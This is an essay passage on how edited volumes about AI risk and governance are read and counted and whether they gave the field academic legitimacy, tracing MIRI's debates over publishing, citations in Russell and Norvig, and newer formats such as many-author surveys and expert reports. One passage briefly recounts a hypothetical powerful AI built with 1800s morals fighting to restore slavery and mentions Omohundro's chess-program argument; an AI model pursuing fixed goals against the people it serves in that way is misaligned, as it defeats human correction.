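Oxford does not publish a figure for total use of its handbook, which rules out the ideal comparison, a direct one with total use of a free book on a similar subject. The free books have public figures, but these leave out a good deal.

The e-book site Unglue.it records 82 downloads of *The Era of Global Risk* through its links, and 23 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. These counts understate interest in the books, because Unglue.it is a minor channel and readers can get *The Era of Global Risk* free from its publisher's site or the OAPEN Library. That book has also had a year longer than the anthology to collect downloads.

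The publisher's figures leave out some readers. Until July 2023, Open Book Publishers could track people who read its books as web pages, but the service it relied on then disappeared. A bookseller dates the printed edition of Beard and colleagues to August 2023, and the anthology came out in September 2024, so the figures exclude anyone who has since read either book as web pages on the publisher's site. They also exclude people who got a copy from a colleague or from one of the many websites the press doesn't monitor. For example, a Vietnamese university includes Beard and colleagues in its repository of open educational resources, which is not among the publisher's listed sources.

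The publisher accepts this as a consequence of letting people share its books freely, and says its totals are lower than actual use. The totals probably do undercount how many times people obtain the books. It's less certain that they undercount reading, since people may not open the books they download.

The data on where readers live have a similar gap. In 2025 the United States had the most recorded use of Open Book Publishers' whole catalogue, followed by the United Kingdom, Singapore, Italy and China. But the press can assign only about 40 per cent of its figures to a country, because most platforms don't supply locations and some readers block tracking. The ranking also covers all the press's subjects, so it doesn't show whether people in Singapore read about existential risk.

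The clearest advantage of an open-access book is that readers can start it immediately, for free. Dawson College in Montreal recommends *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* on its website and notes that it is available as a free PDF. To read the Oxford handbook, a student would need a library's online subscription, a library's print copy or $220. This difference in access doesn't show that more people finish the Cambridge chapters.

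### Chapters without the book

Readers of an edited volume often come across a single chapter first. The P2P Foundation, which documents projects based on sharing and cooperation, has a wiki entry titled *History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It*. It summarises a chapter by SJ Beard and Rachel Bronson in *The Era of Global Risk* and links to a PDF of the entire book. Someone who downloads the PDF for that chapter alone is counted as having downloaded the book, and the publisher cannot tell that they skipped the rest.

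The preface to Beard and colleagues' book has its own PDF and DOI, so a person can download it without the chapters it introduces. Contributors keep the copyright in their chapters, and the book's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share the text for non-commercial purposes, with credit. A teacher can legally put one chapter on a course website, where the publisher will not see who opens it.

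Readers of closed books can also go uncounted. Kristian Repo reformatted Dafoe's Oxford handbook chapter for the "FAIS Governance Autumn 2025 cohort" and put the copy online. It has a new cover page, a table of contents and its own page numbers. If twenty people on the course read the whole copy, Oxford's website would record no views and the handbook's sales would not change.

The copy credits the handbook but contains none of its other 48 chapters. Dafoe cites six of them within the first two pages of his introduction, including those by Garfinkel, Boix and Acemoglu, and he later recommends "this Handbook" as a sample of where useful ideas might come from. A curious student could follow these references to the rest of the book, but one with less time will probably treat the chapter as a separate article and may not remember that it came from a handbook.

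### Reading lists

Repo's copy is good evidence that a course used a chapter from one of these volumes three years after its author wrote it. This gives some support to Macnish's view of the handbook as a starting point for newcomers. But one course doesn't show how common such chapters are in teaching, and "cohort" could mean either a university class or one of the discussion groups that AI safety organisations run outside universities.

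A reliable survey of reading lists would need to choose courses before checking what they assign. Otherwise, it would mostly find the cases that prompted the survey. It would also need to search for chapter authors, not just book titles, because teachers, like authors who cite a chapter, may link to a preprint or to the original version of a reprint.

A survey of public course reading lists would over-represent organisations already in the field, because many universities keep their lists behind a login, while online courses for newcomers to AI safety tend to publish theirs. It would under-represent law schools and departments of public administration, where the Oxford handbook may be most useful.

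Separating required from optional reading would help, since a chapter at the bottom of a long optional list may have no readers. But students skip required reading too. Asking them a few weeks later to explain Dafoe's three lenses would be a better test of whether they had read his chapter than counting downloads.

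## Do edited volumes bring academic legitimacy?

Academic legitimacy means that universities, journals and outside scholars accept a subject as a proper field of research. Nobody can measure that directly, but it is possible to ask whether edited volumes have had any of four more specific effects:

- universities give authors and editors credit for them in hiring and promotion;
- established scholars come into the field through them;
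- later authors use them as a respectable source to cite;
- lecturers find the subject easier to teach because of them.

The evidence is best on citations and worst on hiring. Much of it concerns the early volumes on advanced AI, because some of their contributors publicly debated whether academic publication was worth the effort.

### What the field wanted from publication

The fullest record comes from MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), written before he joined the staff, Luke Muehlhauser urged the institute to publish more, pointing out that it was ten years old and had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. Yudkowsky already had two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, from Oxford University Press, but Muehlhauser evidently did not think they made up for this.

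He expected five benefits. Donors would take the institute more seriously, and its views would look less like those of a cult. Its staff would spend less time on beginners' questions, such as why nobody simply programs an AI to maximise human happiness. Capable outsiders might start working on the problem, and critics might find real mistakes. He mentioned the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who perhaps couldn't risk time on work that no journal had reviewed.

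Muehlhauser also described the effort that academic writing requires. In 2004 Yudkowsky had explained people's "volition" with the example of someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that in a sense this person wants box B. Philosophers would say that the person wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and they have a large literature on what people would want if they were fully informed. A journal would expect Yudkowsky to use that vocabulary or explain why he needed his own. Muehlhauser thought the only way to learn the style was to read hundreds of articles.

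Muehlhauser (2011) soon listed the arguments on the other side in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He noted that papers on websites seemed to have had more influence than the same authors' journal articles, which took a lot of time and money and had to get past reviewers who disliked novelty. He also argued that it was easier to influence academics who already had standing.

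By June 2012 Muehlhauser was the institute's director and had written two chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*. In *Academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he told a critic of academic papers that many busy people use peer review to decide what to read. He said papers also brought credibility, showed that the institute could do serious research, and forced its authors to write clearly. He admitted he had not even thought to list original research as a purpose, because nearly all of it happened in conversations and online.

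The critic replied that academic prestige comes mainly from posts at elite universities, which most of the institute's people did not have. The critic added that anyone who refused to read unreviewed work would probably have found another reason to ignore them. Muehlhauser answered that he cared only about whether particular people thought the work credible enough to read, not about average prestige. He said he had evidence that this had happened but could not yet share it.

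The editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* also wanted credibility. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, by Eden, Moor and colleagues, says that many speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the subject's scientific rigour, so the editors invited peer-reviewed essays for and against. The call for essays, by Eden, Søraker and Moor, asked for about 7,000 words free of "speculative and irrational" argument. Conference organisers had the same worry. *Technological singularity and acceleration studies*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes future technologies, recommended a conference track on the subject partly because "a real computer scientist" was chairing it.

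MIRI then moved away from the kind of writing that filled these books. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) announced that it would concentrate on mathematics, partly because academics take it up more easily. Research on how AI might develop is speculative and depends on assumptions that other researchers may reject, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI. As evidence, MIRI reported that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of its draft results within hours after it appeared on a blog.

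### Hiring and promotion

Anne-Wil Harzing, who advises academics on how to present their record when they apply for promotion, writes in *Stating your case* (2022) that committees often value edited volumes less than authored books or journal articles, even though editors put a great deal of time into them. She recommends counting citations to the chapters as well. The editions of her own textbook on human resource management had about 350 citations as whole books and 951 to individual chapters, so the combined total is almost four times the whole-book count.

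This helps the editor, but a contributor whose chapter has three citations cannot claim the other 1,300. Harzing also writes from experience in management research and offers no survey of promotion committees.

Parts of the safety field shared computer scientists' preference for conference papers over chapters. In June 2015 Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. He listed many measures MIRI used to judge its success, including the number of papers in conferences and journals and the number in prestigious ones, but did not mention book chapters. MIRI's staff still contributed to the 2017 and 2018 volumes, both times with work they had already released elsewhere, so the chapters can't have taken them much extra work.

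Defenders of edited volumes reply that chapters count for more in law and the humanities. Dunleavy reports citation shares that suggest philosophers and lawyers do use chapters more than most scholars. But a chapter can be widely used without earning its author much credit, and many of the humanities scholars in Webster's survey ranked chapters below articles. A chapter may therefore be worth more to a philosopher than to a computer scientist, but still less than an article to both.

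Prominent professors' chapters in the Oxford handbook don't prove much either, because these professors already have secure jobs. The doctoral students who wrote for it would make a better test. Someone could compare the jobs they later got with those of similar students who had no chapter in it, although the editors probably invited the more promising students.

Academic promotion hardly mattered to many of the early authors. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that his researchers' careers did not depend on satisfying a journal, so they would give up on any journal that demanded 30 hours of revisions that did not improve a paper. This saved them trouble, but a subject gains professors only if some of the people writing about it want academic careers.

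### Scholars from outside

*Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden and colleagues, attracted established academics, many of them as critics. In the part on scepticism, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether hopes of immortality as software were science or faith. Eric Chaisson of Harvard argued that a technological singularity would be no more significant than many earlier turning points in the history of the universe. The same part contains a report by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, two leading AI researchers who had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI.

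One of the critics, Colin Allen, was the kind of reader MIRI had hoped for. Muehlhauser's 2011 post lists him among the leading researchers in machine ethics. In the commentary that follows Yudkowsky's (2012) chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Allen called much of the account of engineering "shallow" and compared its advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is correct but no help in practice. He also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. Allen had hoped for more from a book whose editors had promised to turn the singularity into a falsifiable conjecture.

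MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014) explains that the references were old because the chapter was merely an abridged version of one Yudkowsky had written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The volume had brought an outside expert to the institute's work, but he could tell that the work was several years old. The editors still deserve credit for printing his reply beside it, because a subject isn't much of an academic field if its supporters never face an informed critic in print.

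Eden and colleagues collected endorsements from other outsiders on the book's website. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, recommended the book but found the arguments on both sides less interesting than the fact that "many serious people" cared about the topic. This is a kind of acceptance, though he was treating the authors partly as a subject for study.

The endorsements did not lead to a rush of recruits. In February 2014, ten months after the printed book went on sale, MIRI reported that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door" to ask what they could research, though graduate students were asking.

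In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance was perhaps a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the arguments. He would have started from ordinary engineering, arguing that badly designed systems already cause harm and people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, so engineers need to learn how to avoid unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser said that he had once drafted a paper along these lines but that some people were not excited by the approach. If Steinhardt was right, a chapter on accidents like Dobbe's in the Oxford handbook would do more to win over engineers than an argument about superintelligence from the same publisher.

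Reprints are poor evidence that a researcher has joined a field. The 2018 volume includes a paper on adversarial examples by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who are well-known machine-learning researchers, but they had written it for their own colleagues.

### A respectable source to cite

The best evidence that edited volumes bring academic legitimacy is that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, long the standard introduction to AI, summarises a chapter from one. The summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter appears at the end of the textbook's section on ethics and risks, in three and a half pages on whether success in AI might end the human race. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes from these pages. Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their design may be flawed and that the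 system will change as it learns.

Russell and Norvig add that fixed values would not be enough, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to restore slavery. They also mention Omohundro's chess program, from the conference paper that Yampolskiy later reprinted. MIRI welcomed this "mainstream academic exposure".

A chapter in an Oxford book thus reached the standard textbook, in its 2009 edition, in a little over a year. It isn't clear how much the publisher's name helped. The institute put its papers on its own website, where Muehlhauser believed far more people read them. In the passage that MIRI quotes, Russell and Norvig also use an idea that Marvin Minsky "once suggested", without citing a publication. Yudkowsky may still have needed a publisher, since he had no university post and, unlike Minsky, was not one of the founders of AI.

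The comments on Muehlhauser's second 2011 post contain evidence for both views. One reader checked Google Scholar and found that each of Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters had overtaken his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. Another had just read a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers that named three inspirations. Two were famous books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls, and the third was *Creating Friendly AI*, a text by Yudkowsky from 2001 that had never been through a journal or an academic press. (The reader who reported this was still in favour of mainstream publication.)

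In the 2012 discussion, a commenter argued that an idea has to enter the academic literature only once, after which scholars can pass it on without its author's help. This is plausible, and if true, the first respectable chapter on a subject matters much more than the tenth handbook.

At least one citation suggests that the governance handbook lends academic legitimacy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) refers readers who want other definitions of AI governance to three works, including "Bullock et al., 2022", which is probably the Oxford handbook, and Dafoe's 2018 research agenda. Dafoe gives a newer definition in the handbook's opening chapter, but the agenda is cited anyway. So the handbook and a research institute's document both served as respectable sources.

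A respectable source can also be misread. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a group of articles on AI policy, describes the range of opinion and cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also from Oxford University Press, as an example of work by people who "categorically reject AI". Bostrom wanted to make advanced AI safe and believed that it could bring enormous benefits. The citation shows that political scientists knew of his work, but not that they had engaged with his argument.

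### Teaching

The same textbook is the best example of a volume's effect on teaching. According to MIRI, 1,200 universities used it in 2013, so its few paragraphs on Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's arguments probably reached more students than the books that printed those arguments in full. It is unclear how many lecturers assigned those pages, which come near the end of a very long book.

Research students instead need problems small enough for a thesis. MIRI noted in 2014 that graduate students kept asking for these, and that some of their supervisors would have welcomed a ready-made list. It planned to publish short project descriptions, but its examples of success came from conversation. For example, Nick Beckstead wrote his philosophy dissertation on the importance of the far future partly because of talks with the Future of Humanity Institute.

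An edited volume can supply such problems, as the 2017 one did by printing MIRI's research agenda, but a website can do the same. Handbooks are more useful to a lecturer who has to cover a subject in ten weeks and wants one readable chapter on each topic. One course used Dafoe's chapter this way, though it may not have been a university course.

### Can a publisher's name mislead?

Peer review is useful to readers who cannot judge a text for themselves. One commenter on the 2011 posts recalled a speaker at a conference on science and scepticism saying that work without peer review deserved no more attention than the ramblings of a well-known internet crank. Others objected that Grigori Perelman had released his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, as a preprint. One person replied that hardly any other preprints are comparable, and another asked whether anyone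 would have noticed Perelman's if he had been unknown.

Readers who see a publisher's name on a book chapter may assume a review that did not take place. Even a volume that promises peer review can be uneven. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer, who later reviewed the 2018 book quite severely, wrote in August 2013 that the volume by Eden and colleagues contained "papers of widely varying quality", all of them published under Springer's name. If readers notice that weak chapters carry the same publisher's name as strong ones, the name will become less valuable to everyone.

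Review can also improve a chapter. Muehlhauser received comments on his two chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, some useful and some not, and said that using the good ones had made the papers significantly better. He had no obvious reason to flatter the referees, and in the same exchange he was willing to dismiss journals that wasted his time.

Any standing an author gains this way may not extend to their other work. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) quotes a critic with a doctorate in physics who worked in machine learning. He found MIRI's papers on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, "actually interesting", but noticed that none of the results had been peer reviewed. By then people at MIRI had published four chapters on the risks and ethics of advanced AI in a peer-reviewed Springer book, but these didn't improve his opinion of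 the mathematics.

### Did acceptance come before the books?

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, endorsed *Singularity Hypotheses* in March 2013, and the publisher printed the endorsement on the book's sales page. "Finally", he wrote, the singularity "has become" a socially, philosophically and scientifically acceptable topic. This was a strong recommendation for Eden and colleagues' book, but Hutter's wording suggests that the topic was already accepted. He called the book timely because a project to simulate the human brain had just won a billion euros.

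David Wood, a technology executive who chaired a futurists' group in London, read the same book two months later and concluded that "the field is not yet born". The authors disagreed about fundamentals and often seemed to miss each other's main points.

The larger change came soon afterwards, and the people closest to it attributed it to other causes. Soares described a "huge wave of interest" in the year after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and he credited much of it to the Future of Life Institute and a conference it had held in Puerto Rico. Bostrom's book is a monograph, and the volumes edited by Müller and Yampolskiy were not yet out. Philosophy of AI's later *Call for Papers*, which invites commentaries, quotes three philosophers who date the debate about AI and human survival to the release of ChatGPT. The debate began earlier, though most of their colleagues probably first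 noticed it then.

The evidence for Webster's view that handbooks follow a subject's rise is even clearer in governance. Büthe and colleagues cite a 2021 count of 1,459 AI policy measures among members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The first chapters of the Oxford handbook appeared the following year. By then the subject had institutes, funding and a draft European law, and the handbook's editors could recruit political scientists and lawyers who had good reasons of their own to write about it. Müller's book also fits Webster's view, because the publisher suggested it after the journal issue succeeded.

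The strongest case for influence in the other direction is *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It came out before the wave of interest, and Russell and Norvig used it almost at once. In 2012 Muehlhauser was asking people who worked on existential risk how they had come to it. He said that many of them had been "hugely influenced" either by Yudkowsky's two chapters or by *Astronomical Waste*, a journal article by Bostrom. He did not say how many people he had asked or how many each had influenced. The only two he named, Beckstead and Jason Matheny, had come to the field through the article.

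The early chapters therefore probably helped a small number of people to take the subject seriously, and some of those people later built the institutions that made handbooks attractive to publishers. Someone could check whether the handbooks had a similar effect by counting what each of the Oxford handbook's 80 contributors published on AI in the five years before they agreed to write and in the five years after. If many of them had written nothing on AI before and kept writing about it afterwards, the editors' invitations may have brought them into the field. The check would still need a comparison group, because many scholars who were never invited also started writing about AI after 2022.

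### Other ways to publish together

Scholars no longer have to produce a book to get the standing that a joint publication brings, and books are slow. Contributors from MIRI wrote their chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2011 and 2012, and the chapters were published in 2013. In May 2013 the editors called for contributions to a second volume, which came out in 2017.

A special issue gives contributors a journal article, which most promotion committees prefer. Büthe and colleagues introduced one in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in November 2022, with five articles besides the introduction. The editors defined AI and let contributors depart from the definition if they said so. That is a simple way to stop authors from unknowingly using the term in different senses, and it would have answered part of Wood's complaint. But five articles can't cover a field, and few people outside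 political science read the journal.

A survey with many authors can cover much more. Reuel, Bucknall and 31 others posted theirs as a preprint in 2024, and referees then reviewed it on OpenReview, a peer-review website used by machine-learning researchers. The survey sorts open problems by what a regulator might need to do, such as verify a claim, and by what the action applies to, such as data or computer chips. A table shows which problems cryptographers, hardware engineers and other specialists could work on. Unlike 33 separate chapters, the paper has one structure and one set of definitions.

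Expert reports are faster still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) among its lead writers, came out in July after a meeting on 18 and 19 May. It updated a 2025 edition, so the two months between meeting and publication understate the work involved. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several governments' AI safety institutes. The new edition adds a part on how societies can withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Revising a handbook in the same way would mean going back to dozens of separate authors.

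Casper and Mindermann's report sets out what researchers should work on next. They describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report, a larger review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

| Form | Example | Time to publication | Review | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited volume | *Singularity Hypotheses* | One to two years after writing | Peer review, with printed replies | Scholars in several fields |
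| Handbook | *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* | Over two and a half years from first preprints to hardback | Unspecified | Students and newcomers |
| Special issue | Büthe and colleagues | – | The journal's rules | Political scientists |
| Many-author survey | Reuel and colleagues | Preprint in 2024, reviewed version dated 2025 | Referees on OpenReview | Technical researchers and funders |
| Expert report | Casper and Mindermann | Two months after the meeting | Input from over 100 contributors | Governments, developers and funders |

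The expert report has the kind of standing that Muehlhauser wanted in 2011, but that standing comes from the people named on it and owes little to an academic publisher. Those names can mislead readers, just as a publisher's can. Contributors to the Singapore report wrote in a personal capacity, and Reuel and colleagues warn that listed authors other than the two leads do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper. Bengio is listed on both. In an edited volume, readers at least know who is responsible for each chapter.

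Reports that aim at consensus are also a poor guide to what experts disagree about. The journal *Philosophy of AI* is trying something closer to *Singularity Hypotheses*. It invited scholars to write commentaries on a paper in which Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. The paper was already available as a preprint, so critics could start at once.
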